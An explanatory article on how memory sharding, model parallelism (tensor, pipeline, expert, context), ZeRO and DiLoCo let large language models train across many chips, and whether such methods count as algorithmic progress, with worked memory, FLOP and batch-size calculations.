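# Whether memory-sharding and model-parallelism advances count as algorithmic progress

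## What must fit in memory during training, and what is algorithmic progress?

Memory sharding and model parallelism are methods for training neural networks that are too large for the memory of a single chip. Engineers developed most of them in the second half of the 2010s, as language models began to outgrow the hardware. Some place different parts of a model on different chips. Others split the additional data that training keeps in memory across chips, or discard intermediate results and recompute them later. A related technique stores numbers in fewer bits.

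People who study progress in AI usually attribute it to more computing power and better algorithms. Memory sharding and model parallelism are hard to classify as either. They are software, which suggests they belong with algorithms, but they mostly don't change what a model learns from a given amount of computation, which is what most studies of algorithmic progress measure. Whether they count therefore depends on what a chip has to hold in memory during training and on how researchers have defined algorithmic progress.

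### One training step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters (or weights) are the adjustable numbers in its matrices. Its loss is the average error of its predictions. Training lowers the loss by repeating one step on successive batches of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step.

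The training step begins with a forward pass. The batch goes through the model's layers in order, and each layer multiplies its input by its weights. The chip has to store the weights and also each layer's intermediate results, called activations, because the backward pass will need them.

The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first. It uses the stored activations to compute a gradient for every parameter, a number that gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. This adds one gradient per parameter to what the chip holds.

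The optimizer then updates the weights. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance). Adam uses both to calculate each weight's update. Unlike the activations, the two averages must be kept from one step to the next.

The model states are the weights, gradients and optimizer states. Their size depends only on the number of parameters, so an engineer who is short of memory can't shrink them by feeding each chip less text at a time. Doing so does shrink the activations, which also grow with batch size and sequence length.

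### Sixteen bytes per parameter

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on dividing model states among chips, calculates how much memory these states take. It assumes mixed-precision training, in which the chip does the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and the update with 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). Each parameter then needs 2 bytes for its weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer, which stores the momentum, the variance and a 32-bit copy of the weight at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter.

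For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, that comes to 24 GB. The 16-bit weights take up 3 GB, and the other 21 GB is needed only for training. A chip with 32 GB, a large memory at the time, has 8 GB left over. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the same model's activations at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 sequences of roughly a thousand tokens each. Temporary buffers can take several gigabytes more. Free memory also breaks up into pieces too small to use, and in extreme cases the researchers saw runs fail with over 30% of the memory still free.

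The 16-byte total is specific to Adam and these number formats. Another optimizer, Muon, can work with one running average instead of two, which would reduce the total above to 12 bytes. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training on a single eight-GPU machine, budgets for one average. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models of more than a billion parameters with Adafactor, an optimizer that keeps coarser statistics, and gave memory constraints as the reason. Switching optimizers can change what a model learns, whereas dividing Adam's states among several chips leaves the optimizer unchanged.

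OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, its model states take up 2.8 TB, which requires at least 88 chips with 32 GB of memory each, not counting activations.

Chip memory has grown since. NVIDIA lists 288 GB for its Rubin GPU, the current generation, and AMD lists 432 GB for the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states for 18 billion parameters would fill a Rubin GPU, and those for 27 billion would fill an MI455X. Models have grown faster than memory. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes further training of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on 32 GPUs of the generation before Rubin, while another 32 generate text for it to learn from. Even if the 32 training GPUs share the model states equally, each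 must store 744 billion × 16 / 32 bytes, or 372 GB, which is more than its memory holds.

| Model | Parameters | Model states at 16 bytes | Chips of 32 GB | Chips of 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 24 GB | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2.8 TB | 88 | 10 |
| Beam | 501.3 billion | 8.0 TB | 251 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 11.9 TB | 372 | 42 |

The chip counts are minimums because they leave no space for activations. Memory per chip may also not keep rising. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, from August 2026, put the smallest design under test at 192 GB. A month later, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported a move from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones.

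### Why more chips do not help by themselves

Data parallelism is the oldest and simplest way to use many chips. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of each batch. The chips then average their gradients over the network and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. With a hundred chips, a step can cover a hundred times as much text as with one chip in roughly the same time, plus the time spent on communication.

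Data parallelism requires each chip to hold a complete copy of the model states. A hundred 32 GB chips have 3.2 TB of memory between them, which is more than the 2.8 TB that GPT-3's model states require, but under data parallelism each chip would have to hold all 2.8 TB itself. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that standard data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB chips. Adding more chips does not raise that limit. A company using only this method in 2019 could not have trained a model much larger than GPT-2, however much computing power it bought.

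So the obstacle is duplication, since total memory is often ample. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB for its states. Splitting them across 1,024 chips without duplication puts about 16 GB on each, which fits comfortably on a 32 GB chip.

### Counting operations and predicting loss

Memory is one cost of a training run. The other is arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. The usual approximation, which Kaplan and colleagues set out, is

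C = 6ND,

where C is the total training FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N. The backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4N. The formula leaves out a part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text the model can take in at once, but for large models with short contexts that part is small. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) has 3.14 × 10²³.

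Memory grows with N, and arithmetic grows with N times D, but a mixture-of-experts model does arithmetic with only some of its parameters for each token. Beam, for example, uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion. Reflection AI counts 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 21 times as much arithmetic. The chips must still have enough memory to store all 501.3 billion parameters.

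What does the arithmetic buy? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the fitted constants as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with GPT-3's size and token count, these give a penalty of about 0.06 for size and about 0.25 for data. Such a model has been trained on too little text for its size, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the day were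 generally undertrained. Their own model, Chinchilla, performed better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher with the same training compute, a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, found errors in the published constants but kept the form of the equation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice on balancing parameters against data still held.

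The equation has no term for the number of chips or for how engineers arrange the model on them. Memory affects the loss only by capping the parameter count, N. With N capped, training on more text shrinks the third term toward zero, but the loss can't fall below E + A/N^a, however much compute is used.

### Three definitions

In a 2026 essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Ho defines progress in AI software as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Most people call this algorithmic progress, which Ho considers a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data. If reaching a certain loss took 10²³ FLOP in one year and 2.5 × 10²² FLOP two years later, algorithmic progress was fourfold over the period, or twofold a year. Under this definition,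 a program that only completes the same FLOP faster does not count as progress, although in everyday speech it would be called better software.

Researchers measure the effect of a single innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure for improvements that developers add after the main training run. Researchers first train a model with compute C without the innovation, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance. They then measure performance at the same C with the innovation, and estimate C′, the compute that would reach this second level without it. The gain is C′/C. If a new method at 10²³ FLOP matches what the old method would reach at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain is 5.

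*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the idea to pretraining and estimates the move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data at between 1.75 and 4, depending on scale. That change used the same FLOP differently, without new hardware or a new kind of network, so it is about as clear a case of algorithmic progress as the definition allows.

The third step of the procedure implicitly assumes that a larger model would fit on the available hardware. C′ refers to a run that usually nobody has made, and using more compute efficiently generally means training a larger model. By the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, five times the compute calls for about 2.2 times the parameters.

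Effective compute is the training FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gain over some reference method, so it combines the two sources of progress in one number. A run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is how much the reference method would have needed to do as well.

### From chips to effective compute

Chips never run at their advertised speed for a whole training run, because they wait for data from memory and from each other, and some of them fail. Model FLOP utilization, or utilization for short, is the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model strictly requires. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens per second times the FLOP required per token, divided by the peak FLOP per second. Because the numerator includes only required arithmetic,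 the extra work of recomputing activations to save memory doesn't count. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta reached 38% to 41% when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Reflection AI reports 21% for the steady part of Beam's pretraining.

The two percentages are hard to compare because a GPU's peak speed depends on the number format. For training, NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with its 4-bit format.

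With utilization defined, effective compute breaks down into five factors:

effective compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization × efficiency per FLOP.

The product of the first four is the training FLOP, and the last is the efficiency gain over the reference method. For example, 1,000 Rubin GPUs running for 30 days in the 16-bit format at 40% utilization perform about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A recipe three times as efficient as the reference raises the effective compute to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same GPUs could do the computation used to train GPT-3 in a little over two days.

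A better balance of parameters and data raises the last factor, and a faster chip raises the second. It is less clear which factor the memory methods change. Suppose a company in 2020 has thousands of 32 GB chips and plans to train a model with 175 billion parameters. With data parallelism alone, the number of usable chips is zero, however many the company owns. Once its engineers divide the model among the chips, the run can go ahead. N and D are still what the plan specified, the run still takes 6ND FLOP, and the loss is the same as a single chip with unlimited memory would have reached. On paper, then, C′ equals C, because the method made the run possible without changing efficiency per FLOP, which is still exactly 1.

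## How do tensor and pipeline parallelism split a model across chips?

When a model is too large for one chip, tensor parallelism splits the large matrices in each layer so that every chip holds a slice of each matrix. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each chip a few whole layers. With either method, a chip stores weights, gradients and optimizer states only for its own part of the model, so the full 16 bytes per parameter are divided among the chips. The chips have to exchange intermediate results, and the overhead of that exchange limits how far each method can go.

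### Tensor parallelism

Nearly all language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, in which tokens draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function called GeLU to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

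Y = GeLU(XA), Z = YB.

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to divide this calculation between chips with very little communication. With two chips, each holds all of X. Chip 1 also stores the left half of A's columns, A₁, and chip 2 stores the right half, A₂. Each column of XA depends on only one column of A, so chip 1 can compute XA₁ and chip 2 can compute XA₂ without communicating. Each chip then applies GeLU to its own result, which gives chip 1 the left half of Y, Y₁, and chip 2 the right half, Y₂.

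B has to be cut the other way, by rows. The top half, B₁, multiplies exactly those columns of Y that chip 1 already has, and the bottom half, B₂, multiplies those on chip 2. Then

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂.

Both products are the same size as Z, but each entry includes only half of the terms in the corresponding entry of Z. The chips add the two products with an all-reduce, which sums numbers held on different chips and gives every chip the total. A single chip would add the same terms in a different order. Because computers round after each addition, the results may differ, but only in the last digits.

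Cutting A by rows would be worse because the chips would need an extra all-reduce before applying GeLU. Each chip would have only part of the sum that goes into GeLU, and applying GeLU to the parts separately and adding the results does not generally give the right answer. If the two parts are 3 and −2, the correct result is GeLU(1), or about 0.84, but applying GeLU to each part and adding gives about 2.95.

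The feed-forward block needs one more all-reduce in the backward pass. The attention block consists of independent "heads" that can be divided among the chips, and it needs the same number of all-reduces as the feed-forward block. Each layer therefore needs two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it needs 384 all-reduces for every portion of text that goes through both passes.

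These are large transfers. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, put the traffic per layer and chip at

8bsh(t − 1)/t

numbers, where b is the number of sequences, s their length, h the count of numbers that represent each token, and t the number of chips that share the layer. For GPT-3, with eight chips and one sequence of 2,048 tokens, this comes to 176 million numbers, or 352 MB in a 16-bit format, for each of the 96 layers. The chips mostly can't do anything useful in the meantime, because the next block needs the complete sum.

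Tensor parallelism therefore works best among chips with very fast links, usually the GPUs inside one server. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, using 64 copies of the model, each split across eight GPUs. They reached 15.1 petaFLOP/s (15.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second), or 76% of what 512 GPUs would reach if each were as fast as one working alone. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used the same software, Megatron-LM, to split a model of 40 billion parameters across two servers, each chip managed only about 5 teraFLOP/s (5 × 10¹² FLOP per second), less than 5% of its peak. This was a single test, and they were presenting a competing method. But Narayanan and colleagues, who included several of Megatron-LM's developers, also advised keeping tensor parallelism within a server, partly because finer slices leave each GPU with smaller matrix multiplications, which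 GPUs handle less efficiently.

The Megatron-LM paper contains an ordinary algorithmic improvement as well as changes of layout. BERT, an older kind of language model, got worse as Shoeybi and colleagues enlarged it, until they changed where the normalization steps occur within each layer. This change is algorithmic because it alters what the model learns from the same computation. They might not have found it without a way to train models of that size.

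### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. Chip 1 might hold layers 1 to 12, chip 2 layers 13 to 24, and so on. Each stage only has to pass its output to the next one. For the GPT-3 example above, that is about 50 MB in each direction per boundary, compared with 352 MB per layer for tensor parallelism. Ordinary network links between servers can carry the pipeline traffic.

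Pipeline parallelism can leave chips idle. Chip 2 can't start until chip 1 has finished, and in the backward pass the order reverses. If a batch goes through in one piece, only one chip works at any moment.

In *GPipe* (2018), Huang, Cheng and colleagues at Google reduced the time chips sit idle by cutting each batch into micro-batches. As soon as chip 1 finishes the first micro-batch, it passes the result on and starts on the second micro-batch, so all the chips are soon busy. The chips add up the gradients from all the micro-batches and update the weights once, at the end of the batch.

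Some idle time remains at the start and end of each batch. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and one stage takes time f for the forward pass of a micro-batch and g for the backward pass. A chip that never waited would need m(f + g) for the batch. But the last chip has to wait for p − 1 forward passes before anything reaches it, and at the end it waits again while the final micro-batch makes its way back through the other p − 1 stages. The other chips lose the same amount of time at different moments. The idle time, as a fraction of the ideal time, is

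(p − 1)(f + g) / m(f + g) = (p − 1)/m.

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, this is 7/32, or 22%. The whole batch takes as long as 39 micro-batch steps, and each chip is idle for 7 of them, or 18% of the total time. Huang and colleagues count idle time in this second way. With 128 micro-batches, the idle time falls to 5.5% of the ideal time. With one, it rises to 700%, because seven of the eight chips are waiting at any moment.

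Huang and colleagues called the idle time almost negligible once there are at least four micro-batches per stage, which seems optimistic given the 22%. Their measurements fit the formula quite well. With 32 micro-batches, going from two chips to eight made a transformer train 3.5 times as fast. The formula predicts 3.4, and without idle time the speedup would have been 4. They found that 128 chips with 16 GB each could hold a transformer of 83.9 billion parameters, 298 times as many as one chip could without GPipe.

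Using many micro-batches takes up memory in GPipe, because it does all the forward passes first and each chip has to keep some activations from all m micro-batches until the backward passes begin. *PipeDream* (Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an alternative, the one-forward-one-backward schedule. After a warm-up, each chip alternates between a forward pass for one micro-batch and a backward pass for an earlier one, whose stored activations it can then discard. Narayanan and colleagues used a version that still finishes every batch before updating the weights. It has the same idle time as GPipe, but a chip never stores activations for more than p micro-batches, which in the example is 8 instead of 32.

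Narayanan and colleagues also reduced the idle time by giving each chip several smaller groups of layers. With 16 layers on four chips, chip 1 would normally have layers 1 to 4. In their interleaved schedule it has layers 1, 2, 9 and 10. Each stage takes half as long, so the pipeline fills and empties in half the time. With v groups per chip, the idle fraction is (p − 1)/(vm), or 11% in the example with two groups. The chips have to pass data on v times as often, but throughput still rose by about 10%.

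Interleaving can also load the chips' memory unevenly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example with four chips, eight micro-batches and two groups of layers per chip. At peak, the first chip stores activations from eleven forward passes and the last from five. If the first chip instead takes the first and last groups, the second chip the second and second-to-last, and so on, every chip's peak is six passes. The total work is the same, but a model that overflowed the first chip's memory may now fit.

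### A trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs

Narayanan and colleagues combined the methods according to the speed of the links. They used tensor parallelism among the eight GPUs in a server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism to run several copies of the whole arrangement. The number of GPUs is the product of the three:

n = t × p × d,

where d is the number of copies. Their largest model had 1,008 billion parameters, with t = 8 and p = 64. One copy of the model therefore occupied 512 GPUs, and 3,072 GPUs could hold six. At 16 bytes per parameter, each GPU had to store about 31.5 GB of model states, well within its 80 GB.

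The system ran at 502 petaFLOP/s, or 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which is 52% of peak. That figure includes an extra forward pass to recompute activations, which raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The usual definition of utilization excludes this pass and gives about 39%, close to what Meta later reported for Llama 3. Narayanan and colleagues timed training steps but did not train the model to completion, which they estimated would take 84 days with 450 billion tokens.

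In tests with a fixed model and a fixed number of GPUs, a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the throughput. Training would then take twice as long to perform the same computation and reach the same loss. In the formula for effective compute, this slowdown affects only utilization.

### Why data parallelism alone runs out

Developers split a model partly to fit it in memory and partly because data parallelism can use only a limited number of chips, even when the model fits on each of them. Every copy of the model needs at least one sequence per step. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with batches of 1,536 sequences, so data parallelism alone could have used at most 1,536 GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues say that OpenAI used roughly 10,000.

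Making batches too large increases the FLOP needed to reach a given loss. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text, and averaging over more sequences makes that estimate less noisy. Up to a point known as the critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Beyond that point, the number of steps falls much more slowly than the batch grows, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) explains. The chips still process twice as much text per step when the batch doubles, so the run uses more FLOP in total.

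Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured this limit on models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted formula as

critical batch = 22.91 × D^0.47,

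with both the batch and the data D in tokens. For GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, this gives 5.7 million tokens, or about 2,800 sequences of 2,048 tokens. For the 23.8 trillion tokens that Reflection AI used for Beam, it gives 44 million, so 79 times the data allows a batch only eight times as large. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models that Zhang and colleagues trained.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) also predicts slow growth, but derives it from the Chinchilla scaling law. It predicts that the critical batch grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute, so a thousand times the compute would allow a batch about three times as large. The theory is not settled. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the standard account breaks down when developers hold the learning rate steady for most of the run and lower it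 at the end, as is now common. The same paper still finds a batch size that minimizes the data needed to reach a target loss, so larger batches waste some data.

Pipelining does not get around the limit, because it also divides the batch. If d pipelines of p stages each share a batch of B sequences and process them one at a time, each pipeline has B/d micro-batches. To have at least four micro-batches per stage, the number of chips, d × p, can't exceed B/4. For GPT-3's batch that is 384 chips, fewer than data parallelism alone could use if memory were no obstacle. More idle time or an interleaved schedule would allow more chips. Tensor parallelism lets several chips work on the same sequence, so using eight chips per stage raises the limit from 384 to 3,072. This is consistent with the advice of Narayanan and colleagues to use only as much model parallelism as the model needs to fit in memory,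 and then add chips through data parallelism.

Splitting a model leaves efficiency per FLOP at exactly 1 compared with using one enormous chip, or a small cluster with unlimited time, but the batch limit means it can save FLOP compared with data parallelism alone. For example, a company with 10,000 chips and a deadline of a few months could use only data parallelism if the model fits on each chip, but it would have to accept a batch far above the critical size, which would take more FLOP to reach the same loss. Tensor parallelism lets it use the same chips with a smaller batch. The saving depends on how far above the critical size the batch would otherwise have been.

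### Splitting experts and long texts

Since 2024, many of the largest models have been mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router that picks a few of them for each token. Tao and colleagues give an example with 128 experts per layer, of which each token uses four. Expert parallelism splits the model by putting different experts on different chips. The chips send each token's data to wherever its experts are, then collect the results.

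Tao and colleagues use no tensor parallelism. Each of their experts fits on one GPU, so slicing its matrices would gain nothing, and the all-reduces would take bandwidth from the tokens on the same fast links. They keep each set of experts within a server of eight GPUs and use pipeline parallelism between servers. Their largest sustained configuration had 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 64 GPUs by eight-way expert parallelism and eight pipeline stages. Utilization was 38% of the chips' 16-bit peak, although some of the arithmetic used a faster 8-bit format. The test assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work more evenly than a trained router might.

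Context parallelism splits a long sequence across chips, so each chip stores activations for only some of the positions. The feed-forward blocks need no change because they process each position separately, but attention has to be adapted because a token may need information from positions on other chips. One solution passes the necessary data around the chips in a ring. Another, called Ulysses, regroups the data before attention so that each chip has the whole sequence but only some of the attention heads, then reverses the exchange.

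Pipeline schedules have also developed further. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 (2024), a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends at once. Each chip pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so it can compute for one while exchanging data for the other. DualPipe also splits the backward pass in two. A stage has to compute the gradients for its input right away, because the stage before it needs them, but it can leave the gradients for its own weights until it would otherwise be idle. This schedule takes more memory, since the pipeline has to hold two copies of the model's parameters, one for each direction.

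Overlapping communication with computation does not always help, because both use the same hardware. In one test by Tao and colleagues, background communication slowed the experts' arithmetic by 23% to 27%.

### Exact and inexact methods

With some exceptions, the methods so far are exact, meaning that they make the same update to the weights as a single chip with enough memory would, apart from rounding. Many image models normalize activations using averages over the batch, and GPipe takes these averages over each micro-batch, which changes the result slightly. Mixtures of experts need tokens spread fairly evenly, or some chips are overloaded while others wait. Developers therefore add a loss term that rewards balance, so a hardware requirement influences what the router learns. Tao and colleagues found that a router can learn to satisfy this term while the real imbalance grows.

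Software bugs can also make an exact method inexact. In an early version of the Olmo-core system, one micro-batch could overwrite data that the backward pass of another still needed. The corrupted numbers could look normal, so the model could have kept training on wrong gradients unnoticed.

Other methods give up exactness on purpose. PipeDream, in its original form, never empties the pipeline. New batches keep entering while earlier ones are still on their way back, so the weights change while a batch is in transit. With four stages, the first chip might do its forward pass for batch 5 after the update from batch 1, and its backward pass after the updates from batches 2, 3 and 4. Harlap and colleagues found that this mismatch lowers accuracy. Their remedy is for each chip to save the weights it used in the forward pass and use them again in the backward pass. The gradient is then consistent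 within each stage, but it is out of date. On a pipeline of n stages, the update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − ν∇f(w₁(t−n+1), w₂(t−n+2), …, wₙ(t)),

where ν is the learning rate and wₖ(t) stands for the weights of stage k after t updates. With four stages, the first stage's weights are three updates old and the last stage's are current.

Harlap and colleagues reported that PipeDream reached a target accuracy up to about five times as fast as data parallelism. This figure includes any extra steps needed because of outdated weights. But the models were small enough to fit on one GPU, and the gain was largest where slow networks slowed data parallelism.

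Delay should harm training more in longer pipelines. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism*, showed that the maximum delay for S stages is about S² − S/2, or 14 for four stages and 60 for eight, counting each update to a single stage separately. In their bound on how fast training converges, the penalty grows with the square of the delay, and so with roughly the fourth power of the number of stages. The bound describes the worst case for a simplified, randomized version of PipeDream, and the language model in their experiments had only 11.1 million parameters. A developer can't use the bound to work out how much higher a large model's loss would be. Narayanan and colleagues used exact updates and accepted the idle time.

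DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) has been measured at larger scale. It trains several copies of the model, or replicas, separately for a number of steps instead of averaging their gradients at every step, so the links between them can be slower. It then averages the changes in their weights and treats the average as a gradient for a second, "outer" optimizer, which updates the shared model. The exact methods can spread each replica over many chips.

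Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared data parallelism with DiLoCo synchronizing every 30 steps, using the same models and the same number of tokens. They found that the loss under data parallelism is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Because they used 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with N², so a 1% higher loss corresponds to about 19% less compute. The last column of the table applies this conversion to their measurements to estimate the compute-equivalent gain.

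| Parameters | Replicas | Loss with data parallelism | Loss with DiLoCo | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 8 | 3.485 | 3.621 | 0.45 |
| 2.4 billion | 2 | 2.326 | 2.323 | 1.03 |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | 2.326 | 2.351 | 0.80 |
| 10 billion | 2 | 2.090 | 2.086 | 1.04 |
| 10 billion | 4 | 2.090 | 2.096 | 0.94 |

With eight replicas, the smallest model did only as well as data parallelism would have with less than half the compute. At 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty had shrunk to 20%. With two replicas, the larger models did slightly better than under data parallelism, though their loss was only 0.1% or 0.2% lower, which may be partly due to chance. The improvement probably comes from the outer optimizer rather than from dividing the work, because at 10 billion parameters DiLoCo reached the same loss of 2.086 with a single replica. The outer optimizer would count as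 algorithmic progress under the standard definition, and it would be useful on one chip.

Synchronizing less often reduces communication but increases the loss. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this to the replicas drifting apart, which makes the average of their changes less useful for updating the model. When Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion parameters, data parallelism needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second for the chips to spend half their time computing. DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second when it synchronized every 100 steps. A company could then train one model in several data centres with modest links between them.

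Google has since removed the requirement that replicas wait for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program combines updates from whichever replicas are ready, and the others catch up later. The developers report results comparable to those of data parallelism on text and image tasks. They also simulated a cluster of 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year. The cluster did useful work 40% of the time when run as one tightly connected system that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure, and 86% of the time when split into 16 independent replicas. If that held in practice, the cluster would perform about twice as many useful FLOP, a much larger effect than any of the differences in loss that Charles and colleagues measured at 10 billion parameters.

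## How do sharding and activation checkpointing save memory?

Tensor and pipeline parallelism divide a model's computation among chips, while sharding divides only the storage. Every chip still runs the whole model on its own part of the batch, as in ordinary data parallelism, but it stores only a fraction of the model states and gets the rest from the other chips as needed. Sharding doesn't reduce the memory used by activations. Engineers usually reduce that with activation checkpointing, in which each chip discards most activations after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass.

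### ZeRO's three stages

ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), the method of Rajbhandari and colleagues, works because a chip needs most of the model states only briefly. The chip uses the optimizer states only during the update at the end of a step, and a layer's weights only while the batch is passing through that layer. ZeRO has three stages, each adding to the one before.

Stage 1 shards the optimizer states. If d chips train the model together, each stores the momentum, the variance and the 32-bit weights for 1/d of the parameters, and updates only those parameters. The chips then exchange their updated weights, so that each starts the next step with a complete 16-bit copy. For a model with N parameters, each chip stores

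4N + 12N/d bytes.

Stage 2 also shards the gradients. A chip that updates only 1/d of the parameters needs only the gradients for those. As the backward pass produces gradients, the chips send each one to the chip responsible for that parameter, which adds up the contributions, and the other chips delete their copies. This leaves

2N + 14N/d bytes.

Stage 3 shards the weights as well. Each chip permanently stores only its own share and borrows the rest a layer or so at a time. The total falls to

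16N/d bytes.

Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips. Ordinary data parallelism puts 120 GB of model states on every chip. Stage 1 shrinks the optimizer states from 90 GB to 1.4 GB per chip, but the 16-bit weights and gradients still take up 30 GB, for a total of 31.4 GB. Stage 2 reduces the total to 16.6 GB and stage 3 to 1.9 GB. The table shows the memory per chip for this model on different numbers of chips.

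| Chips | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 GB | 120 GB | 120 GB |
| 4 | 52.5 GB | 41.3 GB | 30 GB |
| 16 | 35.6 GB | 21.6 GB | 7.5 GB |
| 64 | 31.4 GB | 16.6 GB | 1.9 GB |
| 1,024 | 30.1 GB | 15.1 GB | 0.1 GB |

In the first two stages, adding chips saves only a limited amount of memory. Each chip needs at least 4 bytes per parameter in stage 1 and 2 bytes in stage 2, so on 32 GB chips a model can't exceed 8 billion parameters in stage 1 or 16 billion in stage 2, however many chips there are. In stage 3, the maximum model size grows in proportion to the number of chips. For a trillion parameters on 1,024 chips, stage 2 would need 2,013 GB per chip, while stage 3 needs 15.6 GB.

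### Two or three numbers per parameter

The first two stages of sharding need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, which averages the gradients with an all-reduce. An all-reduce usually consists of two steps. In the reduce-scatter, each chip sums all the chips' gradients for its own 1/d of the parameters. In the all-gather, each chip sends its totals to all the others. Each step moves about one number per parameter through every chip, so the all-reduce moves about 2N.

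Stage 2 begins with the same reduce-scatter, which gives each chip exactly the gradients it needs to update its share of the weights. Each chip updates its share right away, and the all-gather then distributes updated weights instead of gradients. The traffic is again 2N.

Stage 3 requires one all-gather to assemble the weights for the forward pass and another for the backward pass, because the chips discard the borrowed weights in between. The reduce-scatter for the gradients is the third transfer. The chips don't need an all-gather after the update, since each keeps only its own share of the weights. The total is 3N, or 1.5 times the usual amount. For the model with 7.5 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers, each chip transfers 45 GB per step instead of 30 GB.

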